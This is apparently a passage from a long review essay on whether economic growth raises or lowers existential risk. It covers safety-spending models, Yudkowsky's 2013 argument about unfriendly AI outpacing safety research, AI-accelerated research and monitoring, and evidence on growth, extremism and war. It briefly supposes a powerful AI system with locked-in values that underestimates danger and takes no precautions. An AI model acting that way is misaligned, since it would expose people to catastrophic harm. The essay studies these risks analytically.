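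Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against reading their result as an argument for leaving risky technologies unregulated. In their model, growth makes the world safer largely because it brings severe regulation sooner. The model does not support the view that $x$ should never be far below 1, which is how one could read a response they mention, by the investor Marc Andreessen, to calls for heavy regulation of AI.

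### One planner and many governments

In a comment that another reader quotes in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objects that assuming a single planner for the whole world removes "approximately all of the problem". Such a planner would never pay for nuclear arsenals, and would have learned enough from SARS to stop COVID-19 at the start. Real politicians think about their own careers and terms of office, and even the largest country is a small part of the world. Shulman adds that governments pay for dangerous technology because they fear falling behind a rival or being conquered, and they may have this fear at any level of consumption.

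Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that bad policy could weaken or reverse their conclusion. They cite Shulman and Thornley's 2024 argument that governments do far too little about existential risk even if they discount the future at conventional rates. They reply that growth has a potentially large benefit because it speeds up future safety efforts, and that slowing it lowers cumulative risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh this benefit. They do not say how likely such a failure is.

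Neglect of safety is a separate problem from rivalry, and growth is still useful when neglect is the only problem. If the planner in the simulation always acted as if survival were worth a tenth of its true value, she would begin to buy safety about 80 years later, and the chance of survival would fall from 65 percent to roughly 10 percent. But the hazard rate would still decline eventually, and a ten-year leap forward would still help a little.

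Rivalry could be a bigger problem for the argument. If frightened governments put their extra wealth into weapons and never reduce $x$, the hazard rate keeps rising and growth only brings the catastrophe closer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) accepts that a society aware of growing danger would move along the Kuznets curve, except when coordination fails. Some theoretical work supports a more hopeful view. In one of the models in Currie's *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026), competitors eventually stop racing once they are rich enough, although the outcome is often still inefficient.

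Some protection may also take a fixed number of years to develop, however fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate is technology multiplied by a safety factor that depends only on time, shrinking as $(1+t)^{-2}$ as safety improves. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has a 14 percent chance of surviving. If it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, cumulative risk is infinite. Trust between rival states might reduce risk in this way if it takes decades to build. Faster growth would then be fatal even though safety kept improving.

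### Does the formula fit the danger?

Harris (2023), in *Summary*, describes the philosopher David Thorstad's doubts about the curve. Thorstad considers the curve the best argument that the present danger is temporary, but he objects that Aschenbrenner's early model treats consumption as the source of risk, when the most worrying dangers plausibly come from technology. The threat of bioterrorism, for example, grows with people's ability to synthesise and distribute biological material, which consuming less would not necessarily reduce.

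Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model meets this criticism. The hazard rate now depends directly on technology and rises as technology advances unless policy changes. Consumption matters because people must give some of it up to control the technology. This seems to answer the complaint about consumption well, but Thorstad also doubts that more work on safety would be enough. People could do little about a large asteroid with existing technology. If they learned to deflect asteroids, they might use the same technology for mining or war, which could make an impact more likely.

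In the newer model, this doubt is about the assumption that beta is larger than alpha. If it is not, society cannot keep reducing the hazard rate without becoming poorer, and catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that beta is larger because survival would otherwise be impossible, not because they have estimated alpha and beta from evidence about particular dangers. That is reasonable for illustrating how the curve could arise, but it gives no independent reason to think that it will.

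Equally reasonable formulas can lead to different conclusions. Alpha and beta are constants in the model, but they might change with each major invention. A cheap defence against all engineered diseases would make safety easier to buy, while a weapon that anyone could make at home might leave hardly any safety that money could buy. Even a correct estimate from the past century might therefore be a poor guide to the next one. The claim that richer people should be willing to pay more for survival depends much less on such changes than the claim that their spending will work.

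The benefits might also come too late. One participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* accepted that if advanced AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, a boom could raise short-term risk and its long-term benefits might never arrive. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes a similar failure, in which developers lock in the values of a powerful AI system before anyone realises that growing consumption is increasing the danger. The system may then underestimate the risk and take no precautions.

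Gamma is also uncertain, and it matters a great deal. In a later paper on AI, Jones finds that models with a gamma of 1 give existential risk remarkably little weight, because large gains in consumption can outweigh it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies in support of a value above 1. But in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell argues that people's saving and attitudes to financial risk cannot show how fast utility grows over time, and that behaviour affecting their risk of death is more informative. The same measured amount of consumption might be worth more in 2025 than in 1500. If so, utility could keep growing even though financial data suggest that it is approaching a ceiling.

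### Evidence from health and pollution

NBER's *Research Summary* (2013) reports that health spending had risen as a share of national income in every OECD country with data for the period. American institutions surely caused part of the rise in the United States, but they could not explain the same trend elsewhere. Hall and Jones attribute it to the wealth effect. As people get richer, additional consumption becomes less valuable to them and life becomes more valuable, so they pay for increasingly expensive ways to live longer. Their estimates imply that health will take 33 percent of American spending by the middle of the century and that its share will keep growing as long as income does.

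This supports the claim about preferences, though the 33 percent is projected from a fitted model, not observed. The evidence applies less well to existential risk. A patient who buys an operation gets most of the benefit, while a country that pays to prevent a global catastrophe gets only part of it. Patients and doctors can also learn which treatments work because they see many cases of a disease, but nobody can learn this way from existential catastrophes.

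Pollution is a closer comparison, because controlling it usually takes a government. 2PM describes the usual pattern, in which growing economies first pollute the air and later pay to clean it, and infers that growth "builds its own seatbelts". This is most plausible for local smoke, since the voters who pay for cleaner air also breathe it. Greenhouse gases spread across borders, so much of the benefit of one country's cuts goes to other countries, and Shulman cites global climate policy as a case where countries have failed to overcome this problem. Existential risk is more like climate change than smoke, because the benefits of reducing it also cross borders.

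*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes that models in which wealthy societies turn towards safety seem consistent with data. There is little evidence about existential safety itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that 300 years ago people hardly had the concept of a man-made existential catastrophe and apparently spent nothing to prevent one. By 2020, according to an estimate by Ord that they cite, the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of its output. They think this figure greatly understates the real effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and measures that people take mainly against smaller disasters. The increase fits the wealth effect, but people also learned about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases during those 300 years, and they might have spent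 as much on protection without becoming richer.

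## Does growth speed dangerous research more than protective research?

Wealth can buy safety only if somebody knows how to provide it. Growth could bring dangerous inventions and the defences against them forward together, but it may speed up one more than the other. If it brought a dangerous invention forward by ten years and the defence against it by only five, people would spend five extra years unprotected.

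### Long chains of insight

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, argued that growth speeds dangerous AI research more than protective research. FAI stands for Friendly AI, an advanced system whose goals are good for humanity. Yudkowsky accepted that growth had done a great deal of good and might be the main reason life is better now than in the Middle Ages. But he thought the future depended on whether Friendly or unfriendly AI came first.

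Yudkowsky thought friendly AI requires a theory of how a system can improve itself without losing its goals, and a way to give it the right goals to begin with. Each insight depends on earlier ones, so a hundred researchers cannot do the work in a hundredth of the time. Unfriendly AI can be built without such a theory. Many teams can develop the pieces at once, somebody can put them together without fully understanding them, and computing power can make up for some of the missing insight. A growing economy provides more researchers and computers for both projects, but he thought it would speed up unfriendly AI more. He therefore preferred a world in which unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one in which it was due in 2035.

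He expected readers to object that growth also gives altruists more money for safety and produces more geniuses who might work on it. He answered that the same growth funds the rest of the AI field and supplies it with geniuses too.

Yudkowsky asked whether a conscientious person should avoid chances to speed up growth or seize them. He was reluctant to publish his own ideas for raising growth, even though he doubted anyone would act on them. He did not propose slowing the economy. He thought an attempt would probably achieve very little and that many ways of trying would be risky.

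One commenter gave a numerical example of a related argument, in which unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, and the world does 10 units a year on unsafe AI and 1 on safe AI. Without growth, unsafe AI arrives after 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5 percent a year, it arrives after about 35. In either case, only about a twentieth of the safety work is done by then, so growth does harm in this example only by leaving less time for something else to change the balance between the two.

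If interest in safety grows by 10 percent a year for reasons unrelated to the economy, researchers in the stagnant world finish the safety work after about 55 years, long before the deadline. In the growing world, they have not finished when unsafe AI arrives, even if economic growth adds its full 5 percent to the pace of safety work. Another commenter expected it to add less.

### Replies from 2013

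Katja Grace, another AI researcher, thought growth would have the opposite effect on parallel work from the one Yudkowsky described. If the population stays the same, growth lets each person get more done in a lifetime. Robotic cars, for example, would free the hours researchers now spend driving. One researcher could therefore do in sequence what several would otherwise have shared, each of them starting out ignorant. This should help research that depends on long chains of insight.

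Grace's point is strongest where growth saves researchers time or gives them better tools, and weaker where growth draws more people into AI. A difficult idea may also take just as long to think of in a rich country as in a poor one. The people building unsafe AI would get more done each year too, so it would still arrive sooner.

Another commenter doubted that serial work was such a bottleneck, because institutions such as peer review already let many mathematicians build on one another's results. The commenter also suspected that a prosperous society puts a larger share of its effort into work with no quick payoff, which describes safety research better than AI research.

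Paul Christiano objected that the argument depended on too many assumptions. He listed five, including that serial depth is the main difficulty in making AI safe and that the relevant work was already under way in 2013. He gave none of them better than even odds and put the chance of all five below 1 percent. Yudkowsky replied that almost anything looks improbable if you divide it into enough steps. He thought some of the five overlapped and others were very likely. Multiplying Yudkowsky's odds gives the argument roughly a one-half to two-thirds chance of being right.

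Christiano also argued that growth has benefits. It speeds up what people are trying to do, including education and better government, but it does not speed up ageing or natural disasters, and it speeds up wars and accidents less than proportionally. A faster-growing world should therefore go through fewer wars before it reaches any given technology, and people should learn more in a lifetime. Yudkowsky asked how this would lead to safer AI in practice. Christiano gave modest examples, in which someone correctly decides to delay running a system, or researchers are more likely to listen to a sound argument about which approach is safer. Yudkowsky conceded that growth might have enough such benefits to outweigh the harm, and said the debate had made him question his conclusion, though not reject it.

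The cause of the growth also matters. Research is such a small part of the economy that it can easily move in the opposite direction from output, as in the commenter's example of a cold war that slows growth but speeds up military research. Yudkowsky agreed, saying he would much rather have "high growth and total peace" than the reverse. He expected companies to settle for AI that works as a limited tool more easily than a nation at war would. His argument therefore applies to growth with everything else held equal, and growth rarely happens that way.

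### Safety that keeps its own time

Christiano and Yudkowsky both reasoned about things that growth does not speed up. If wars and insights into safety each come at a fixed rate per decade, faster growth means fewer of both at each stage of technology.

The second possibility is the one in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, with its safety factor of $(1+t)^{-2}$. If technology grows as $(1+t)^k$, cumulative risk for any $k$ below 1 is

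$$X=\int_0^\infty (1+t)^{k-2}\,dt=\frac{1}{1-k}.$$

The hazard rate in this example starts at 1 per unit of time, which is very high if the unit is a year. The last column below shows the results when the hazard rate is a tenth as high throughout.

| $k$ | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival | Chance of survival at a tenth of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% | 82% |
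| 0.9 | 10 | about 1 in 22,000 | 37% |
| 1 or more | infinite | 0 | 0 |

A lower starting hazard helps a great deal when technology advances slowly, but it does not change the point at which catastrophe becomes certain. People might not notice that they had passed this point, because when $k$ is between 1 and 2 the world still becomes safer every year, but too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

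The result changes if growth speeds up safety too. Suppose the safety factor is $(1+t)^{-m}$ instead. Cumulative risk is then $1/(m-k-1)$, as long as $m$ exceeds $k$ by more than 1. If faster growth raises $k$ from 0.5 to 1, risk stays the same when $m$ rises from 2 to 2.5. If $m$ instead doubles to 4, cumulative risk falls from 2 to 0.5, and the chance of survival rises from 14 to 61 percent. In this example, growth lowers the risk whenever it adds more to $m$ than to $k$. If it adds less to $m$ than to $k$, it raises the risk even though it also speeds up safety.

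### What drives AI capability

Yudkowsky was more confident that slower hardware progress would help than that slower economic growth would. He thought a world where hardware improved by only 4 or 5 percent a year would have a much better chance of survival, because its programmers would need better algorithms and people would have more time to find ways to increase human intelligence. Hardware has not slowed to that rate, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*.

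The world economy grew by only a few percent a year in that time, so general growth cannot have been the direct cause. Investors moved money into AI, and chip factories switched to making AI processors. Earlier growth had made this possible, since the chip industry was already producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. An extra percentage point of growth today would affect AI much less than a decision by a few large investors. Money also doesn't guarantee success. According to Second Thoughts, only five companies have been able to spend the billions a leading model costs, and three of them are getting little success for it.

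Algorithms have mattered even more than the size of training runs. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. That was less than outsiders had generally estimated, although a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that the largest models may have used more. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

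This fits only part of Yudkowsky's 2013 argument. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes how developers train a model to predict a huge body of text and then find out what it can do. Nobody knew beforehand how accurate the predictions had to be before models became good at mathematics or hacking. Yudkowsky was therefore right that people could build powerful AI without a theory of how it works. But Pachocki also notes that researchers have missed simple insights for years at a time, and he thinks that finding more of them could suddenly make training much more effective. Progress in capability therefore also depends on insights, which more money does not always produce sooner.

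### When AI does the research

AI now does part of the research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it attributes most of it to the use of AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

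Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Karthik Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. If AI quadruples effective labour and compute stays the same, progress is only about 2.1 times as fast. If compute quadruples as well, progress is four times as fast. On this account, money still strongly affects the pace, but more through experiments than through ever larger training runs.

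The effect of this on the balance between capability and safety is harder to judge. AI might remove the bottleneck that worried Yudkowsky. Pachocki reports that one of OpenAI's models began to resolve open mathematical problems one after another, including questions his colleagues had thought about for a long time. Long chains of mathematical reasoning no longer depend on human thinkers, so a safety theory made up of proofs might now come much faster.

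But much safety work also consists of people finding out what a system is doing and deciding whether to trust it. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where success is comparatively easy to check. Judgements that a model is safe are usually less well specified and harder to check. Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and to monitoring, but he thinks these will probably not advance fast enough to make it acceptable to speed up training as much as possible. This is a forecast, but he knows both kinds of work in detail, and his view is close to Yudkowsky's conclusion.

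Figures on spending are scarce. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety work received about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. That is about one unit for every 16 that went to other work, compared with one for every ten in the commenter's invented example. Comparing computing power exaggerates the imbalance, because safety research usually needs less of it than training the largest models does, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

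One week at one company also cannot show whether safety's share rises or falls as the company gets richer, which the argument about growth depends on. The share can also change within weeks for other reasons. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work while it delayed training its next model, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow.

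### Vaccines and pathogens

In biotechnology, dangerous and protective research use much of the same knowledge and equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that favouring vaccines over pathogen engineering, as Bostrom recommended, may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

Yudkowsky's argument does not carry over directly, because a vaccine does not obviously need longer chains of insight than a weapon. The delay comes after the discovery, when the vaccine has to go through trials, factories have to produce it and people have to agree to take it. An attacker needs only one pathogen that works and does not have to wait for a regulator. Money can shorten part of the vaccine's delay, since a rich government can test several vaccines at once and build factories before the results are in, but it cannot make the human immune system respond faster. If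 growth made pathogens much quicker to design while trials took as long as before, the situation would resemble Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample.

There are also reasons to expect growth to do more good here than in AI. People want protection from ordinary diseases, so a richer society pays for vaccine research even if nobody is thinking about extinction. A late vaccine can still save everyone who has not yet caught the disease, whereas in Yudkowsky's race a theory of safe AI is useless if it arrives after unsafe AI. Governments can also stockpile protective equipment, improve ventilation and monitor wastewater before an outbreak begins, without knowing which pathogen will cause it, and these measures depend much more on money than on time.

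## How growth and slumps affect democracy, extremism and war

Growth may also affect existential risk by changing how people and countries treat one another, an effect that models of technology and safety spending leave out. If growth makes countries more tolerant and democratic, and democracies rarely fight each other, growth should make a catastrophic war less likely, and a long slump should make one more likely. The evidence is much better for some links in this argument than for others. Growth can also make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power.

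### Friedman's claim

The economist Benjamin Friedman (2005) defines growth as a rising standard of living for the clear majority of citizens in *The Moral Case for Growth*, an article based on his 2005 book *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*. He argues that societies with this kind of growth usually become more tolerant, fairer and more committed to democracy. When living standards stagnate, he argues, most societies make little progress of this kind, and many go backwards.

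Friedman (2007), in *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy*, explains this by arguing that people judge how well off they are by comparing their lives with their own past and with the lives of people around them. He thinks satisfaction from one comparison can partly replace satisfaction from the other. People who live better than they used to, and expect to do better still, care less about staying ahead of immigrants or minorities, but they care more if their incomes stall.

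On this account, the rate of growth matters more than the level of income. People get used to whatever they have, so a rich country can become intolerant if it stops growing, and a poor country that grows quickly can become freer before it is rich. Most people also have to share in the growth for it to have these benefits. Between 1973 and 1993, American income per person grew by 1.7 percent a year, but median family income grew by only 0.3 percent.

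Friedman's evidence is mostly historical. Anti-immigrant violence in the United States largely disappeared during the industrial expansion after the Civil War, and hostility returned during the long farm depression of the 1880s and 1890s. Congress passed severe immigration quotas in 1921 and 1924, after two downturns, and did not replace them until 1965, during a long boom. In Germany, the Nazi Party won only 2.8 percent of the vote in 1928, before the Depression.

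Friedman admits that the United States in the 1930s fits his argument least well, because the Depression led to a more open society and a stronger democracy there. He suggests that the distress was so severe and widespread that Americans felt they were all in the same sinking ship. But he says the Depression hit Germany harder than any other European country, and Germans did not respond this way, so something besides the slump must have made the difference. His other counterexamples are Bismarck's introduction of social insurance in the 1880s, the Asquith government's reforms in Britain before the First World War, and the Matignon Accords in France in the 1930s.

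Friedman replies that he is describing a tendency, not a law of physics. That is fair, but a tendency with exceptions is hard to test with selected episodes. Wilkinson, reviewing *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, admired the book's scholarship but complained of its "theoretical fragility".

Friedman also predicted in 2007 that China would probably move towards democracy if incomes there kept growing as they had for the previous quarter of a century, by an average of 7 percent a year. China has become much richer since then and is still a one-party state, though he gave no date and had already listed it as an exception in 2005, along with Singapore and Saudi Arabia. South Korea fits his theory better, because democracy there followed rapid growth after a delay, but China matters far more for the risk of war between great powers.

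### Votes for the far right

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 general elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. Its results on the far right begin in 1919 because the researchers could not reliably classify extremist parties before then. On average, far-right parties won about 6 percent of the vote in the five years before a systemic banking crisis and about 10 percent in the five years after it, while the far left made no comparable gains. With controls for growth and inflation, the far right's share rose by about 30 percent of its earlier level. In Norway, for example, the right-wing populist Progress Party went from 3.7 percent in 1985 to 13 percent in 1989, two years after a banking crisis.

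Funke and colleagues found nothing similar after ordinary recessions, or even after deep slumps without a banking crisis, in which output per person shrank by an average of 5.8 percent a year. This is a problem for Friedman's argument, because if falling living standards were enough to turn people against outsiders, any deep slump should help the far right. Perhaps voters forgive a bad harvest or an oil shock more easily than a crisis they can blame on bankers and politicians.

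The effect was also temporary. It peaked about five years after a crisis and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after eight. But far-right parties kept gaining long after the 2008 crisis. According to Equitable Growth's *Understanding the role of immigration and economic factors in boosting support* (2025), they now have much more influence on policy and have gained a share of power in countries such as Italy and Sweden. The crisis may have helped them at first, but it cannot easily explain gains made after its effect would usually have faded.

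Ordinary changes in growth seem to have a small effect on support for the extreme right. Brueckner and Gruener (2016), in *Growth and Extremism*, used twice-yearly surveys of how people in 16 European countries intended to vote between 1970 and 2002. When growth was one percentage point slower, support for the extreme right was just over 0.1 points higher, compared with average support of 1.6 percent. The level of income had no clear effect, which fits Friedman's theory, and they wrote in VoxEU's *Global crisis and political extremism* that their results support it. They got similar results using only changes in growth caused by world oil prices, so the relationship probably isn't just due to extremism harming the economy.

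Their paper also gives a much larger figure for the more equal half of the countries, of up to one point of extra support for each point of lost growth. They found no clear effect in the more unequal half. By the estimate for all 16 countries, a five-point slowdown in growth would add about 0.7 points of support, far less than the gain after a typical banking crisis. Rao, Raschky and Tombazos (2018) also found that small falls in income raise the far right's vote share in Europe.

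Brueckner and Gruener doubt that Friedman's mechanism is enough, because it does not explain why disappointed voters choose extremists over a moderate opposition. They suggest that voters fear an extreme-right government's unpredictability, since a government that takes money from one minority may later target a different group. People who expect their incomes to grow have more to lose from this. Their model predicts the weaker effect in unequal countries, but Friedman could explain that too, since average growth there is a poorer guide to what most people earn. EconPol's *Economic Causes for the Rise of Populism* reports that in Germany, a one-point rise in the share of households below the poverty line is associated with a half-point rise in the extreme right's vote share.

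For great-power war, the most important case is interwar Germany. The Nazis won 18.3 percent of the vote in 1930 and over 40 percent in March 1933, and Hitler then started the most destructive war in history. But the statistical evidence is weakest for these years. When Funke and colleagues compared each country with its own average, the effect of crises on the far-right vote was about as large in the interwar years as later, but the interwar estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from chance and depended partly on Germany and Italy. Since 1945, banking crises have regularly helped far-right parties, but none has put a government like Hitler's in charge of a great power. The average gain of a few points is therefore a poor guide to how likely a crisis is to bring such a government to power.

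### Rain, crop prices and civil war

Slumps might also cause violence directly. This is hard to test because an approaching war damages the economy before the fighting starts. To avoid this problem, *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) looked at how civil conflict responded to the part of economic growth that rainfall could predict. Wars do not cause droughts, but in African countries with little irrigation, a dry year could noticeably reduce national income.

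In 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999, a five-percentage-point drop in growth raised the chance of civil conflict the following year by more than 12 percentage points. Conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths occurred in 27 percent of the country-years studied, so this was an increase of nearly half. Miguel and colleagues suggest that militias can more easily recruit young men who have no better work, especially where the state is too weak to stop them. The effect was no smaller in the richer or more democratic countries.

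Ciccone (2011), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, objected that the study had measured changes in rainfall from one year to the next. Rainfall usually returns to normal after an unusual year. If a country gets 1,200 millimetres of rain one year and its normal 1,000 the next, rainfall has fallen by 17 percent without a drought. Ciccone showed that the result came mainly from unusually wet years two years before a conflict, not from dry years just before it. When he extended the data to 2009, he found no robust link between rainfall and conflict.

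Miguel and Satyanath (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, repeated their analysis using the amount of rain instead of the change in rainfall. A five-point drop in growth now raised the chance of conflict by about 9.5 points, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also found that rainfall no longer predicted economic growth in these countries after 1999. This is a good answer to Ciccone's longer series, because if rain no longer affects income, the lack of a link between rain and war is not evidence about income and war. But it also means that researchers cannot use rainfall to test whether slumps still cause civil wars.

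Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, studied changes in the world prices of countries' exports. They found that these price shocks had no effect on whether new conflicts began, even when large shocks hit high-risk countries. But rising prices made existing wars slightly shorter and less deadly.

In *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, Ciccone (2025) reanalyzed Bazzi and Blattman's data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. Bazzi and Blattman had weighted each price by the country's recent exports, so their index changed whenever the mix of exports changed. Political trouble can disrupt exports before a war begins, so the index may mix the effects of that trouble with those of prices. Ciccone kept the weights fixed and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in agricultural prices cut the chance of a new civil war by about 30 percent.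 His work in 2011 had weakened the case that slumps cause civil war, and this result strengthens it again.

The effect of income on conflict also depends on where the income comes from. Ciccone cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Blair and colleagues, in which higher farm prices reduced conflict but higher oil and gas prices increased it. Higher farm prices raise the wages of people who might otherwise fight, whereas higher oil prices make oil fields more worth fighting over.

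All this evidence concerns civil wars, mostly in poor countries. Miguel and colleagues left wars between states for later research. Civil wars have killed about three times as many people as wars between states since 1945, but evidence about why unemployed farmers join militias is of little use for predicting whether two nuclear powers will fight.

### Does income bring democracy?

Rich countries are more often democratic than poor ones, and many political scientists concluded that higher income leads to democracy. In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues objected that some countries may have become both rich and democratic for the same historical reasons. They therefore compared each country with its own average over time (country fixed effects), and the correlation disappeared. Countries whose incomes rose faster than others' did not tend to become more democratic.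 A separate test with instrumental variables, the method used in the rainfall study, also found no causal effect.

Income and democracy have risen together over the past 500 years, but Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this to the different paths that countries took early in their development. In a 2005 version of their paper, they controlled for the historical causes of development in former European colonies, and the correlation disappeared even without fixed effects.

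*Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the original paper's method was bound to find no significant effect of income on democracy, and that a small change to the method reveals a strong one. The objection has some force because incomes and political systems both change slowly, so comparing a country only with its own recent past throws away much of the evidence. Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2014), in *Income and Democracy*, accepted the original paper's average effect of zero but found that higher income made former colonies less democratic and other countries more so.

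These studies test the effect of the level of income, whereas Friedman is mainly interested in whether it is rising. Still, his forecast for China required rising incomes to bring democracy within decades, and Acemoglu and colleagues found no effect over that timescale. Russia is also a difficult case for him, because it held openly contested elections in the 1990s while its economy was collapsing, and President Putin tightened his control during the boom that followed.

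### Democracy, markets and peace

Democracies rarely go to war with one another. This pattern has been described as "the closest thing we have to an empirical law" in international relations (quoted in Imai and Lo, 2021, *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*). Critics suspect that something else, such as wealth or shared interests, makes countries both democratic and peaceful towards each other.

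No experiment can settle whether democracy causes peace, so Imai and Lo calculated how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the link. Their method comes from the 1950s debate over smoking. If smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, a hidden trait can explain the whole difference only if it is at least nine times as common among smokers. Imai and Lo found that a hidden factor would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs of countries to explain the peace between democracies. By this measure, the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

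In *The Capitalist Peace*, Gartzke (2007) found that economic development, free markets and similar interests between states all made military disputes less likely, and that they accounted for the effect usually credited to democracy. In a chapter for the Cato Institute, Gartzke (2005) traced part of the idea to Nobel Peace Prize winner Norman Angell, who argued that development makes conquest unprofitable by changing how countries produce wealth. An invader can seize farmland or a mine much more easily than the skills and business relationships that a modern economy depends on.

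Imai and Lo tested Gartzke's economic variables as possible hidden causes of the democratic peace. According to the paper's supplement, only financial openness in the 1980s was distributed unevenly enough to explain away the effect of democracy, and only for one measure of conflict. This is strong evidence that no single economic factor explains the democratic peace, though several together might explain more. The result doesn't rule out a separate effect of markets, so democracy and trade could both reduce the risk of war.

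The usual objection to the capitalist peace, as *Commercial Peace Update* (2005) notes, is the First World War, which Europe's great powers fought despite trading heavily with one another. In *The Invisible Hand of Peace*, McDonald examines that war and the conflict across the Taiwan Strait, and still concludes that the capitalist peace has historically been stronger than the democratic one. He recommends that American foreign policy promote economic liberalisation rather than democracy.

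The difference matters for great-power war. The democratic peace applies to pairs of democracies, but the United States faces China and Russia, which are not democracies. Growth could reduce the danger through this route only by making them democratic, and the evidence that it will do so soon is weak. If Gartzke and McDonald are right, growth could help even if both countries stay authoritarian, because richer countries with open markets would have less to gain from war.

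### When one power grows faster than another

Growth also lets countries spend more on arms. If a country always spends 2 percent of its output on its armed forces, its military budget doubles whenever its economy does. If its rival grows equally fast, the balance between them need not change, though a war could become more destructive. But rivals seldom grow at the same rate. In less than 15 years, an economy growing at 7 percent a year doubles in size relative to one growing at 2 percent.

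In the 1950s, the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that a major war is most likely when a dissatisfied rising power catches up with the dominant one. War is costly, and both could gain from a bargain instead. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that they may still fight because a rising power cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later.

For example, an established power might have a 70 percent chance of winning a war today but only a 40 percent chance in 20 years. If the winner gets something worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting, war today is worth 60 to the established power. In 20 years, its rival could expect 50 from fighting and would accept no less in a settlement, which would leave the established power with at most 50. The established power therefore does better by attacking now, even though the war wastes 20 that the two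 could have shared.

Nuclear weapons make attacking early much less tempting. If fighting does 40 worth of damage to each side, war today is worth only 30 to the established power. In 20 years, its rival could expect only 20 from fighting, so a peaceful settlement might leave the established power with as much as 80. It could still get less than 30 if the rival bargained very hard, so some reason to attack early remains.

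Before 1914, some German leaders feared that Russia's growing army and railways would soon make a war unwinnable, so they wanted to fight before then. Historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the war, but the fear shows that growth in one country can alarm another even while trade between them is flourishing.

This danger does not depend on how tolerant people are at home. Rapid growth in China might make Chinese society more tolerant, as Friedman would expect, and still frighten the United States. Slower growth would not necessarily be safer. It would reduce the shift in power, but it might also strengthen nationalists in China. Leaders who believed their country's relative strength had peaked would also have a reason to fight before it declined.

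## Self-interest: when it protects against catastrophe and when it does not

Hardly anyone wants to die in a catastrophe, so a more selfish world would not obviously be more dangerous. Much depends on the kind of selfishness. It can mean that a society cares only about its living members, that each person or country leaves others to pay for safety, or that powerful people are indifferent to the harm they do. A society that cares only about itself still has good reason to prevent its own destruction. But its members may fail to pay for protection, or want something so badly that they risk everyone's lives to get it.

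### What a selfish society would pay

When American agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses this reasoning to estimate what a society should spend on preventing an AI catastrophe if it gives no weight to future generations. He compares the problem with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

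In his model, the best share of income to spend on safety, $s$, satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\eta\,\delta\,\tilde V.$$

Here $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, $\delta$ is the risk, and $\tilde V$ is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones's cautious values are 0.01, 1 percent and 180, and their product is 1.8 percent.

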